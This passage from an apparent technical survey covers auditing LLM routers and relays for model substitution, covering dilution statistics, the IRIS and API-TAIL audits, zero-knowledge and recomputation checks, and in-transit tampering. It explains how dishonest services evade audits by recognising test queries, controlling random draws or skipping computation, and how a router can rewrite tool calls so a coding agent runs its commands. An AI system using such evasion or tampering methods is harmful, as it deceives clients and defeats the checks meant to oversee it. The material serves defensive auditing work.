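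Wu and colleagues can't say what caused the gaps. A relay might lower the model's reasoning effort, return stored answers or add instructions. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Either the model was reading a long hidden prompt, which could lower its accuracy without any change of model, or the relays were misreporting usage. The study also found relays that returned tool calls the client had forbidden, a form of tampering that can occur even with the right model.

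Relays that the rule didn't flag may also be substituting models. To see what their rule would miss, Wu and colleagues simulated relays by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models. The rule flagged every simulated relay in which Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 25% of the answers sold as Opus, but only 4% of those in which GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, supplied 25% of the answers sold as Astra. These figures are optimistic because the team had picked the questions using responses from the same cheaper models.

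### The arithmetic of dilution

Those mixtures are examples of dilution, substitution on only a fraction of queries. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the answers that a client receives as

Q = (1 − e)P + eR

where P is the distribution of answers from the honest model, R is the distribution from the substitute, and e is the fraction of queries that go to the substitute. An honest service has e = 0, and one that always substitutes has e = 1.

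Suppose an auditor has a rule that marks some answers as atypical of the advertised model. It marks a = 2% of the honest model's answers and q = 50% of the substitute's. The auditor should then see atypical answers at the rate

f = (1 − e)a + eq = 0.02 + 0.48e

With e = 0.3 the rate is 16.4%, about eight times the honest rate. With e = 0.05 it is only 4.4%. The auditor can turn the formula round to estimate e from the observed rate:

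e = (f − a) / (q − a) = (0.164 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.3

The auditor can only estimate the rate of atypical answers from a limited number of queries. Out of 200 answers, an honest service would produce about 4 atypical ones on average, a service with e = 0.05 about 9, and a service with e = 0.3 about 33. If the auditor flags a service at 8 or more, it wrongly accuses an honest one just under 5% of the time. It catches nearly every service with e = 0.3, but only about two-thirds of those with e = 0.05. Estimates of e are also imprecise when e is small. With 200 queries and a true e of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.03.

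To catch 90% of diluting services while accusing at most 5% of honest ones, the auditor needs about 30 queries at e = 0.3, about 450 at e = 0.05 and about 8,000 at e = 0.01. The number grows faster than e shrinks because the auditor has to detect a small rise in atypical answers above the honest model's rate. When the rise is small compared with that rate, halving e roughly quadruples the number of queries.

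If the honest model never produced an atypical answer, a single one would be proof. The auditor would then need only enough queries to expect to meet one, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin put at

m = ln(1/δ) / (eq)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the dilution. For δ = 10%, this gives 16 queries at e = 0.3 and 93 at e = 0.05, so halving e only doubles the work. A good test therefore looks for answers that the substitute gives fairly often and the honest model almost never gives.

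More queries can't correct a wrong value of a. Suppose an honest provider runs the advertised model with slightly different settings that raise its rate of atypical answers from 2% to 4.4%. The formula returns e = 0.05 even though the provider has substituted nothing, and a larger sample only makes the auditor more confident in the false result.

### How an IRIS audit works

Zhang, Zhang and Qin built an audit called IRIS around this model of dilution. The auditor requests random output, such as a coin flip, a number within a range or a string of eight digits. LLMs are poor at producing random numbers, and each has its own biases, such as overusing certain digits or avoiding repeats. The requests have no correct answer for a model to memorise, and the auditor needs only the text of the responses.

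The auditor begins by sending these requests to a trusted source of the advertised model, usually its developer's API, and to a library of likely substitutes. A program turns each response into 179 numbers that describe its format, the frequency of each symbol, the runs of repeated symbols and similar features. The auditor trains a classifier on these numbers. For any new response y, the classifier estimates the probability that each model in the library wrote it, and IRIS turns the estimate for the advertised model into a score:

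s(y) = −log(estimated probability that the advertised model wrote y)

A high score means that the response is atypical. The auditor sets a cut-off and calls any response above it a "tell".

The auditor next runs a pilot using only responses from known models. To plan a test for dilution, the auditor measures how often the honest model and each substitute produce tells (the rates a and q from the worked example). For each kind of request, the auditor then calculates how many queries would keep both false alarms and misses below chosen limits. The auditor picks the cheapest kind that works against every substitute on the list.

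Planning a test for complete substitution works a little differently, because every response then carries evidence. The auditor averages the scores over m queries and measures how often a batch from the honest model looks more suspicious than one from the substitute. This error falls exponentially as m grows:

log(error) ≈ A − I·m

In the pilot, the auditor estimates A and I from batches of up to four queries, then extrapolates from those estimates with a margin for caution. If A were 0 and I were 0.5, reducing the error to 1% would take ten queries. In a test on models from the Qwen3 family, planning the number of queries this way met the target for 87% of model pairs, compared with 73% when every pair got the same number. Both methods used about nine queries on average.

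The auditor then fixes the plan, including the type of request, the number of queries and the cut-offs, before sending anything to the suspect service. This prevents the auditor from sampling until a suspicious result appears. Finally, the auditor sends the planned queries, counts the tells and raises a flag if the count reaches the threshold. IRIS also estimates e and identifies the most likely substitute. If the real substitute isn't in the library, its tell rate q is unknown, and the auditor can only assume the highest possible value, 100%. In the worked example, that would give a lower bound of 0.15 for e, half its true value.

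Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested the method on responses they collected from 17 models through OpenRouter and mixed to imitate a diluting gateway. The 17 models form 272 pairs of advertised model and substitute, of which 218 passed a margin test, meaning that the substitute's responses differed enough from the honest model's. On those 218 pairs, the method detected dilution at e = 0.3 using 80 queries, with a mean power (the chance of catching it) of 0.85. The false-positive rate was 0.017. When they removed the true substitute from the library, power fell only to 0.78.

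The 54 pairs that failed the margin test matter more than their number suggests, because many were close relatives, such as two models from the Qwen3 or GPT-4 family. A cheaper relative is a natural choice for a router operator trying to save money without annoying customers. If the test caught none of the 54 pairs, its average power over all 272 would be 0.68. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness with Astra and Luna, using factual questions instead of random numbers.

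### Honest providers also differ

The false-positive rate of 0.017 applies when the honest responses come from the endpoint the auditor calibrated on, but in practice an auditor calibrates on one provider and tests another. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also ran IRIS on one open model hosted by several OpenRouter providers, and it told the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantisation and the low-level code that performs the model's arithmetic.

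This shows how sensitive the test is, but it also limits what an auditor can conclude from a flag. An auditor who calibrated on one of these hosts and tested another would probably raise a flag, even though both ran the advertised model. That flag would be useful to a client that had paid for full precision, but it would be poor grounds for accusing the host of selling a different model. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, affects the test less. When the team changed only the temperature, IRIS estimated e at 0.04, compared with 0.53 after a real change of model.

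Simpler signals, such as response time, are even easier to misread. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend avoiding an endpoint if the standard deviation of its response times exceeds 15% of the average. In measurements by Lin, Wan and colleagues, the official GPT-4o API varied by 35% to 67%, so it would fail if an auditor applied that rule to individual responses.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a service as honest if it runs the advertised model under any of a range of legitimate settings. Its test distinguishes a change of settings, which shifts all the answers in a batch slightly, from dilution, which leaves most of them unchanged and makes a few very strange.

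The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, which limits the method to models with public weights. It sends ordinary prompts to the service, one response each, and then runs its own copy over the returned text to see how surprising each token is. For a response of L tokens, the score is

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √V

Here s_t is the surprise at token t, defined as minus the log of its probability, and H_t is the expected surprise at that point under the model. V is the total variance of the surprise over the response. A typical response scores near zero.

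The auditor doesn't know the temperature that the provider used, so it tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause. The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, it runs its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chooses a limit that at least 95% of honest batches pass under each configuration. For batches of 200, the limits ranged from 5 to 8 responses.

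Mei and colleagues checked the method on 26 ordinary endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. But when they left settings that penalise repetition out of the configurations, the test raised a false alarm in 27% of audits of the model developer's own endpoint.

The researchers measured detection by mixing in answers from six cheaper or older models. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, a test of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The table shows some of these results.

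| Advertised model | Substitute | Response length | Detected at e = 0.05 | Detected at e = 0.10 | Detected at e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | up to 400 tokens | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | up to 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, third-party host | up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
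| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | up to 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Models from another family are easy to detect, and the previous release of the same model is the hardest. The last two rows test the same substitute release on two different platforms, so detection also depends on how the host runs the substitute. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised detection at 10% dilution from 69% to 93% for the third-party host, but left it at zero for the developer's platform.

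These figures aren't directly comparable with those for IRIS, which come from tests on different models, with a higher rate of dilution and fewer queries. The choice between the two methods depends mostly on whether the advertised model is open or closed. Outside auditors can't run their own copy of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so they need a method like IRIS and must assume that the developer's API serves the genuine model. For an open model, API-TAIL offers better protection against false accusations. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

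### Complications for routed queries

A router that adds hidden instructions can make even a carefully calibrated API-TAIL test unreliable, because the test scores each response as though the model had received only the auditor's prompt. Mei and colleagues tested one Qwen endpoint documented as adding its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. A router that adds approved text to every request could also be flagged, even if it always used the right model.

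Automatic model selection makes expensive models harder to test. A request for eight random digits is easy, so a router that works as intended will send it to a cheap model and correctly name that model in the response. The auditor learns nothing about what happens to hard queries that the provider says go to a frontier model. To test the frontier model, the auditor has to request it by name, where the service allows this, or write queries hard enough to be routed to it.

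An auditor can also mistake fallback for dilution. If a provider fails and the router openly switches to a second model, the mixture of answers looks the same as dilution. The auditor therefore has to group responses by the model the router named for each, and test only whether that model produced them.

### Services that recognise a test

Before either of these tools appeared, Cai, Shi and colleagues argued in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that no software-only test could reliably catch a determined cheat. They tried the main methods of the time against a provider that replaces a model with a quantised version of itself. Text classifiers that can usually tell different models apart scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed, with Llama-3-70B, for example, scoring 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8-bit precision.

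The researchers also evaluated model equality testing, which statistically compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the real model. When the provider sent only 20% of queries to an 8-bit version, the test detected it about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. Asking for deterministic output didn't help. Over 100 queries, the text from commercial services never exactly matched what the researchers generated locally with the same model, because hardware and software differ.

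The newer methods have weakened part of this case. IRIS and API-TAIL can detect many substitutes at rates of 10% to 30%, at least when the substitute is a different model. Quantisation is still a problem, because API-TAIL's results are too uneven for a client to rely on for detecting reduced precision. It almost never flagged the 4-bit Qwen endpoints. On long responses it flagged the 4-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits, though some of those endpoints also ignored the temperature setting or added a system prompt.

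Cai and colleagues' most serious objection is that a service can treat test queries differently. It can send a query to the genuine model when it recognises a likely test, for example because the prompt comes from a public benchmark, and send everyone else's queries to a cheaper model. The auditor then receives answers only from the genuine model, so the service passes the audit however many queries it includes.

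A router that recognises only some test queries can still make substitution much harder to detect. Suppose it diverts 30% of ordinary queries but recognises nine out of ten test queries and answers those honestly. The auditor then sees an e of 0.03 instead of 0.3. With the rates from the earlier example, the auditor would need about 1,000 queries to catch the router instead of about 30.

IRIS looks exposed to this, since few ordinary clients send 80 requests in a row for random digits. Zhang, Zhang and Qin include experiments with reworded requests and with a probe-aware gateway. Rewording can defeat a filter that matches exact phrases, but it is at best a partial defence, because the prompt must still call for random output and a router can learn to recognise that task in any wording. The auditor could also spread the queries over many accounts and mix them with ordinary ones, which would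 make the pattern less obvious but leave each request just as unusual.

API-TAIL has an advantage here because it works with ordinary prompts. The published tests used conversations, programming questions and mathematics. In principle, a client could also score answers it had already received in its normal work, so the router would have no separate test traffic to recognise. The client would still need the model's weights and a calibration suited to its own prompts, and hidden text from the router could still cause false alarms.

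Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that a cheaper model can be made to pass some fingerprint tests.

Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its words are a much stronger signal of substitution than the words alone, but providers can withhold these probabilities or supply genuine ones only for queries they recognise as tests. The researchers see more promise in running the model inside an enclave. Both enclaves and checks that use other internal data from the computation need the provider's cooperation.

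Without that cooperation, an audit can still make cheating less profitable. To pass, a router must run the promised model on every query that might be a test. This costs its operator almost nothing if the tests are easy to recognize, such as requests for random digits. But if the tests resemble the hard questions that clients send every day, the operator must also pay for the expensive model on many of those questions, and loses much of the savings from cheating.

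## Checking that a named model produced the answer

A cooperating provider can give a client evidence about an individual answer by supplying data from inside the computation. Several methods do this without trusted hardware, ranging from a mathematical proof of every step to a quick re-run on another machine. They differ widely in how much computation they require and in what cheating they fail to detect. All of them need a reference for the advertised model, such as a commitment to its weights. Routing complicates this because the client may not learn which model answered until the response arrives, and a router with hundreds of models needs a reference for each.

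### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a model with committed weights produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once. For each query, it runs the model, records the intermediate values and produces a proof that these values follow from the weights and the input. The client checks the proof using only the commitment, the input and the output.

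Most of an LLM's computation is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less computation than calculating it. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Calculating the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker who picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr needs only about 50 million, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail the check.

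Recent proof systems use a related technique called the sumcheck protocol. Each entry of C is a sum:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj

Random challenges reduce the claim about all these sums to a claim about one random combination of A's entries and one of B's. If B holds the layer's weights, the provider proves the value of B's combination from the weight commitment. A holds the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the provider proves the claim about A next, working backwards layer by layer from the answer to the client's input. For steps that are not simple sums, such as turning scores into probabilities, the provider proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a fixed table.

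These systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime p, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes two difficulties this causes. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies between machines, so the provider must first build an integer version of the model with every rounding step fixed. Arithmetic modulo p also can't distinguish a number from the same number plus p. Sable uses a prime near 2^31 for speed, and sums inside a large model can come close to that size. Unless the proof also limits the size of every value, a dishonest provider could change the computation and still pass verification.

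The proof therefore covers the integer version, which differs somewhat from the model people know by that name. On a standard test text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice for the next token as the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores changed less, with two Qwen3 models staying within 1.7 points of their original scores on MMLU and GSM8K. But the provider still has to serve clients the integer version, because answers from the ordinary one would often fail the proof.

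### Current proving times

Proofs have become much faster since zkLLM appeared in 2024. In the table, zkLLM's time comes from *DiFR* (2025) and zkGPT's from *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). The DeepProve times are measurements from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and the last two rows come from Solberg.

| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
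| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 803 s for one forward pass |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | under 25 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | a model with 270 million parameters | 270 s for 64 tokens, 1,278 s for 1,024 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, 398 s for 16,384 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table is more useful for seeing the general trend than for ranking them. A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, and generating an answer takes one pass per token. At zkLLM's speed, proving each pass of a 2,000-token answer separately would take about 18 days. Sable covers the prompt and the whole answer in one proof. DeepProve's results also depend on the machine. With 32 processor threads and a DeepProve backend, *Bits Under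 ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, on only 16 tokens.

Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A router sending one query a second would reach that number in under six hours. For now, Sable suits open models and auditors who can handle large proofs.

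FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 MB. According to Solberg, though, its default policy checks only one token, the model's top choice to follow the text so far. An optional policy checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened version still verifies as a complete reply. The answer about warfarin and ibuprofen could therefore end just before the warning about bleeding and still pass verification.

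### Tying a proof to the right model

Suppose the router sends the warfarin question to the cheap general model, obtains a valid proof from its provider, and puts the specialist's name on the answer. The proof matches the general model's commitment, so if the client's software takes the commitment from the router's response, it will accept the proof and display the wrong name. To catch the router, the client has to look up the specialist's commitment in a list that the router can't change, such as one signed by the model's developer, and check the proof against it.

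The proof also has to cover the query and the answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts everything into one public statement, which in simplified form is

(model_id, request, response, client nonce, provider nonce)

Here model_id is the commitment to the model and its settings, and a nonce is a value used only once. If the statement omitted the response, a router could attach a genuine proof to a different answer. Without the request, the router could reuse an answer to another question, and without the client's nonce it could return an old answer to the same question. When the statement includes all five, changing any of them makes the proof fail.

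With routing, the model receives the rewritten request R_m, but the client knows only its own request R_c. A proof about R_c would fail whenever the router had added text, even if the addition was permitted. The inference proof therefore needs to refer to a commitment to R_m, and the router's separate proof that the rewrite was permitted must use the same commitment. Song's model_id covers hidden prompts that the provider sets in advance, but the router may add different text to every query.

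A commitment doesn't prove that the committed weights belong to the named model. For an open model, anyone can check this by downloading the weights and recomputing Sable's commitment. For a closed model, outsiders can check only that the provider is still using the weights it committed to, and the provider might have committed to a smaller model from the start. Someone with access to the weights has to inspect them and attest that they belong to the named model.

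A router with 500 models would need 500 commitments, plus an integer version of each model if it used a system like Sable. Every model update needs a new commitment, and clients have to know which one is current. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Some providers will offer no commitment, so a dishonest router can easily avoid verification by claiming that the verifiable model failed and falling back to one that offers no proof. A client that wants every answer verified has to exclude models without proofs from its fallback list and accept more failed requests.

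### Fingerprints from inside the model

An approach that takes less computation is to check some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for marketplaces where small companies and individuals rent out computing power to run open models. A trusted platform connects clients with these providers and prepares the check for each model.

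The platform trains two small networks together, using only activations from the advertised model. The provider runs the first network on the model's final-layer activations for the prompt and returns the result, a vector of about 4 KB. The client runs the second network on this vector to predict a label used only for this test, then compares the prediction with the label it computes directly from the prompt. Another model's activations give poor predictions because the networks weren't trained on them.

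This basic form of the check is easy to fool. A provider that can compute the label can search for a vector that produces it without running any LLM, and this worked 99.90% of the time. SVIP therefore gives the client a 48-bit secret that changes the label. The provider receives only an encoded form of the secret, which its network combines with the activations. This lets the provider produce the right vector without being able to compute the label.

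Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. The check wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest responses and accepted fewer than 3% of responses from substitute models. Those error rates are too high to judge a single answer, but if both are below 5%, combining the checks on 30 queries brings both below one in 100,000. Each check takes less than 0.01 seconds.

A provider can still attack the secret by collecting data. With 400 to 800 prompts under one secret, it could train an adapter that made a small model's activations pass about half the time. It could also pose as a client, collect pairs of secrets and their encodings, and train a network on them to work out new secrets. This never succeeded with 10,000 pairs, but with 200,000 the network recovered 12% to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. The platform therefore has to change secrets regularly and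 eventually retrain its networks. Retraining takes up to 1.5 hours per model on one graphics processor, so a pool of 500 open models could take a month.

The substitutes in these tests had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results give little evidence about whether the check would detect a quantised copy or a close relative of the advertised model. A more basic problem is that the vector depends on the prompt, not the answer. A provider could process the prompt with the advertised model to get a valid vector, then write the answer with a cheaper one. This would save most of the cost of a long answer, because generating text token by token takes most of the time.

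SVIP also requires a trusted platform to issue the secrets, and in a routed service that platform may be the router. A dishonest router can give the secrets to the provider, so the client would need a separate party to train the networks and hand out the secrets.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't need a secret. The provider commits to all the activations from a run, and the verifier asks it to reveal the values along randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.44 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove the same model. But the provider has to reveal the weights along each path, which rules the method out for most closed models. Its security also depends on experiments showing that different models produce distinguishable activations,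 which might not hold for a new kind of substitute model.

### Hidden tokens in private prompts

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts from private inference, which lets a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. One approach computes directly on encrypted data. A faster one, secure multi-party computation, splits the data among several machines so that none can read it alone.

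The client inserts a few extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. It picks them from a public list of short sequences for which a trusted party has already computed the model's output. It sets the attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence each other, so that the sentinels affect only one another. The provider runs the model and returns its logits, the scores for every possible next token, at every position. The client compares the scores at the sentinels with the precomputed ones and uses the others to choose the next token of the answer.

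The provider can't tell which tokens are sentinels, so it can't save effort by treating them differently. If three sentinels are added to a 100-token prompt, it has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing their positions. But it can skip tokens at random. If it skips half of them, about 12% of the time it will skip none of the sentinels, and the check will pass even though the answer is based on half the prompt.

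To stop this, a second version of the protocol adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens. The client uses a small network that recognises the pattern in the model's output with about 99% accuracy. The protocol requires a match at every position. If errors at different positions were independent, an honest provider would fail on 63% of 100-token prompts at that accuracy. The client would therefore have to allow some mismatches, and a dishonest provider could hide skipped tokens among them.

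This version needed 22 seconds to generate one token with Llama-2-7B and about 38 minutes for 100 tokens. That is roughly 15 times faster than zkLLM on the same hardware, but zkLLM is no longer a strong baseline. Sable proved 4,096 tokens of a much larger model in 92.5 seconds, though on a newer processor and without hiding the prompt from the provider. Sentinels are therefore best suited to a client that already uses private inference.

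Checks that rely on sentinels and multi-party computation conflict with ordinary routing. A router that can't read the prompt can't choose a model based on its content, so either the client has to choose or the selection has to run on private data too. If the router read the prompt and then encrypted it, the router would place the sentinels and could reveal them to the provider. Multi-party computation also fails if all the machines collude, so one company must not control them all. Every model in the pool needs its own table of stored scores, and even a minor update to the model's weights makes its table out of date.

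### Running the answer again

Someone else with the model's weights can check an answer by recomputing it. Generating text is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. A verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process the prompt and answer together in one parallel pass. VeriLLM, a system for networks of independent machines, is built around this shortcut. It works as follows:

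1. Each machine, or node, registers a hash of the weights it hosts and puts down a deposit.
2. For each query, a scheduler uses publicly checkable random numbers to pick one node to answer and several to verify.
3. The answering node commits to its activations as it generates the answer.
4. The verifiers recompute the activations and commit to their own results before seeing the original ones.
5. A random draw selects positions at which the nodes have to reveal their values.
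6. Nodes lose their deposits if the values differ by more than a set tolerance.

Steps 4 and 5 are meant to catch verifiers that approve everything to save work. Verification requests also look like ordinary ones, so a node can't easily behave honestly only when it is being checked.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VeriLLM* that verification takes about 1% as much work as the original inference, but the figure varies widely with the query. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, so it gives 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. For one of their own performance tests, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, it gives 80%. The formula is a rough guide at best, because the actual saving depends on how much faster the hardware runs in parallel.

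Matching activations don't prove that the advertised model generated the text. A node could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over it once to produce genuine activations. To catch this, a verifier also has to check that the advertised model would have produced each token. This is simple if the model always outputs its most likely token. If it samples at random, many tokens are acceptable, and the check can reject only unlikely ones unless the random numbers are also fixed. Song points out that if every token complies with the sampling rule, the node's procedure amounts to speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up a model using a smaller one.

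VeriLLM assumes that most nodes in the network are honest, but dishonest nodes may still dominate the small committee that checks a particular answer. If they reject a good answer, the node that produced it can appeal to a larger committee. If they accept a bad answer, the node that produced it has no reason to appeal, so an honest verifier has to submit proof of the error.

In a routed service, the client can compare the registered hash with the published weights of the model named in the response. But verifiers must see the exact text the model received, including the client's prompt and anything the router added. The pool also needs several independent hosts for every model. A closed model usually has no outside host, so no independent party can run the check.

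### What the tolerance can hide

Recomputation needs a tolerance because computers round floating-point numbers after every step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order of additions varies with the chip, software and batch size. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

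Verifiers avoid this last problem by keeping the tokens of the original answer and comparing only the numbers computed in producing them. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090, and 1,240 of 3,584 activation values matched exactly. When the Nvidia card ran a quantised version, only 29 did. Pal and colleagues found a clearer gap in their sentinel scores, which differed by at most 10.9 between honest runs, at least 471 after a single step of further training, and at least 3,499 after 8-bit quantisation. However, their honest runs varied only the batch size, and a network of different chips would need a wider tolerance.

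*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a wider tolerance lets through. At each token, it compared the next-token probabilities from the provider's model with those from a high-precision copy of the advertised model. The measure was total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. The distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens with an honest 16-bit version of LLaMA3-70B, 1.7% with an 8-bit version, and 11% with LLaMA3-8B as a substitute.

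Guo and colleagues then flagged any answer with too many such tokens, setting the limit so that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would fail. They had only a few thousand answers, so they estimated that rate by extrapolation. The test flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a substituted model, depending on the model and the kind of question. It flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit version of the named model, so a provider that quietly uses lower precision will usually pass the check on a single answer.

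Song's system proves a random sample of the steps behind each answer. With its default thresholds of 50%, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that skips just under half of the computation or replaces just under half of the tokens. It does cover a router that sends the whole query to a cheaper model, because that makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering both thresholds to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

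Some shortcuts are hard to rule out with any threshold. A model processing a long text gives most earlier tokens very little weight, so a provider can skip many of them without changing the results by more than normal rounding does. For a small Qwen model, Song estimates that this could cut computation by up to 12% to 15% on texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34% to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

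A change can also be numerically small and still matter to the client. A provider that deletes "not" from "do not take ibuprofen" in a 200-token answer alters only 0.5% of the tokens. Song's guarantee would not cover that change even with a 10% threshold.

### Auditing a random sample

A check that is too expensive to run on every answer, or that often misses a bad one, can still catch a provider that cheats regularly. Suppose an auditor checks 1% of answers at random, the router substitutes a cheaper model on 10% of queries, and each check reliably detects a substitute. Each query then has a 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 chance of exposing the router. Over 3,000 queries, the chance of at least one catch is

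1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 = 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

The auditor has to check only about 30 answers to get this result. Guo and colleagues also arrive at 3,000 queries, but in their example the auditor checks every answer and each check catches only 1% of the bad ones. An auditor who combined that weak check with a 1% sample would need about 300,000 queries. Their test is much better at catching a change of model, with a lowest measured detection rate of 42%. At that rate, about 70 checks would expose a router that substitutes another model on 10% of queries.

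The first of two conditions for the calculation is that the answer is fixed before anyone chooses which queries to audit. Otherwise, the router could run the advertised model whenever it learned that an audit was coming. In IMMACULATE, the provider sends a commitment to its internal scores with every answer, and the auditor identifies itself only afterwards. The provider then has to show that the committed scores produced the answer and measure how far they are from the advertised model's scores.

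A provider can evade random checks if it controls the random draw. Some systems derive the choice of what to check from a hash of the provider's own commitment, so a dishonest provider can keep changing the commitment until the draw misses the incorrect parts. Song's sample sizes are set to account for 2^64 such attempts. Random numbers from an independent source, published after the commitment, would prevent them.

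The other condition is that the router can't predict which queries will be audited. If it recognises nine out of ten audit queries and answers those honestly, the chance of catching it in the example falls from 95% to 26%. Guo and colleagues assume that the auditor's queries look like everyone else's, which is as hard to arrange here as in a black-box audit. It is safer to audit a sample of real clients' queries after they have been answered, but the clients have to agree to this.

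Auditing only a sample of answers makes slow checks practical. In the IMMACULATE prototype, recording the scores slowed normal service by 1% or less, while checking an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. The prototype runs that check inside an enclave, so it depends on trusted hardware. A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof instead, but each audit would take more computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation needed for a proof by proving only a sample of the layers used to compute an answer. The method scaled to Llama-2-70B, though only in one run. Substituting a whole model affects every layer, so even a small sample could expose it, but a provider that tampered with one layer would often escape detection.

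A high chance of catching the router doesn't protect each client. In the example, the router substitutes about 300 of the 3,000 answers, and the audit finds about three of them. If a client sends 50 of the queries, the chance that an audit exposes a substitution in its own answers is only 5%.

Substitution is also harder to detect in models that receive little traffic. If the specialist medical model handles 1% of queries, it answers 30 of the 3,000, and a router that substitutes every one of them has a 26% chance of being caught. The auditor can fix this by auditing each model separately. Detecting 10% substitution with 95% probability then takes 29 reliable checks per model, or 14,500 for a pool of 500, however little traffic a model gets.

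## Tampering in transit and signed responses from providers

The router can change an answer on its way to the client, even when the advertised model wrote it. This is most dangerous for coding agents, which let a model edit files and run commands on the user's computer. The model requests each action with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a terminal command. If the router rewrites the tool call, the agent runs the router's command as though the model had chosen it.

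### Two encrypted connections with a gap between them

Clients normally connect to routers over TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. TLS protects data from outsiders, but not from the party at the other end of the connection. A client that uses a router sends requests to the router's address instead of the provider's, so its encrypted connection ends at the router. The router decrypts the request, decides where to send it and opens a second TLS connection to the provider. The response comes back the same way.

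Between the two connections, the router holds everything in plaintext, including the prompt, the files an agent has read, any passwords in them and the model's answer. Luo, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) that a router can change the answer without breaking any encryption, because the user has set it up as a legitimate endpoint. The user agreed only to let the router read the traffic, but nothing technical stops the router from changing it.

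A request can also pass through several routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that each router can read and change the messages, while the client typically configures only the first. For example, a developer might buy access from a reseller who buys it from a larger aggregator, which in turn uses OpenRouter. A single dishonest router anywhere in that chain can change a message, and the honest ones can't detect it.

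### Malicious routers on the open market

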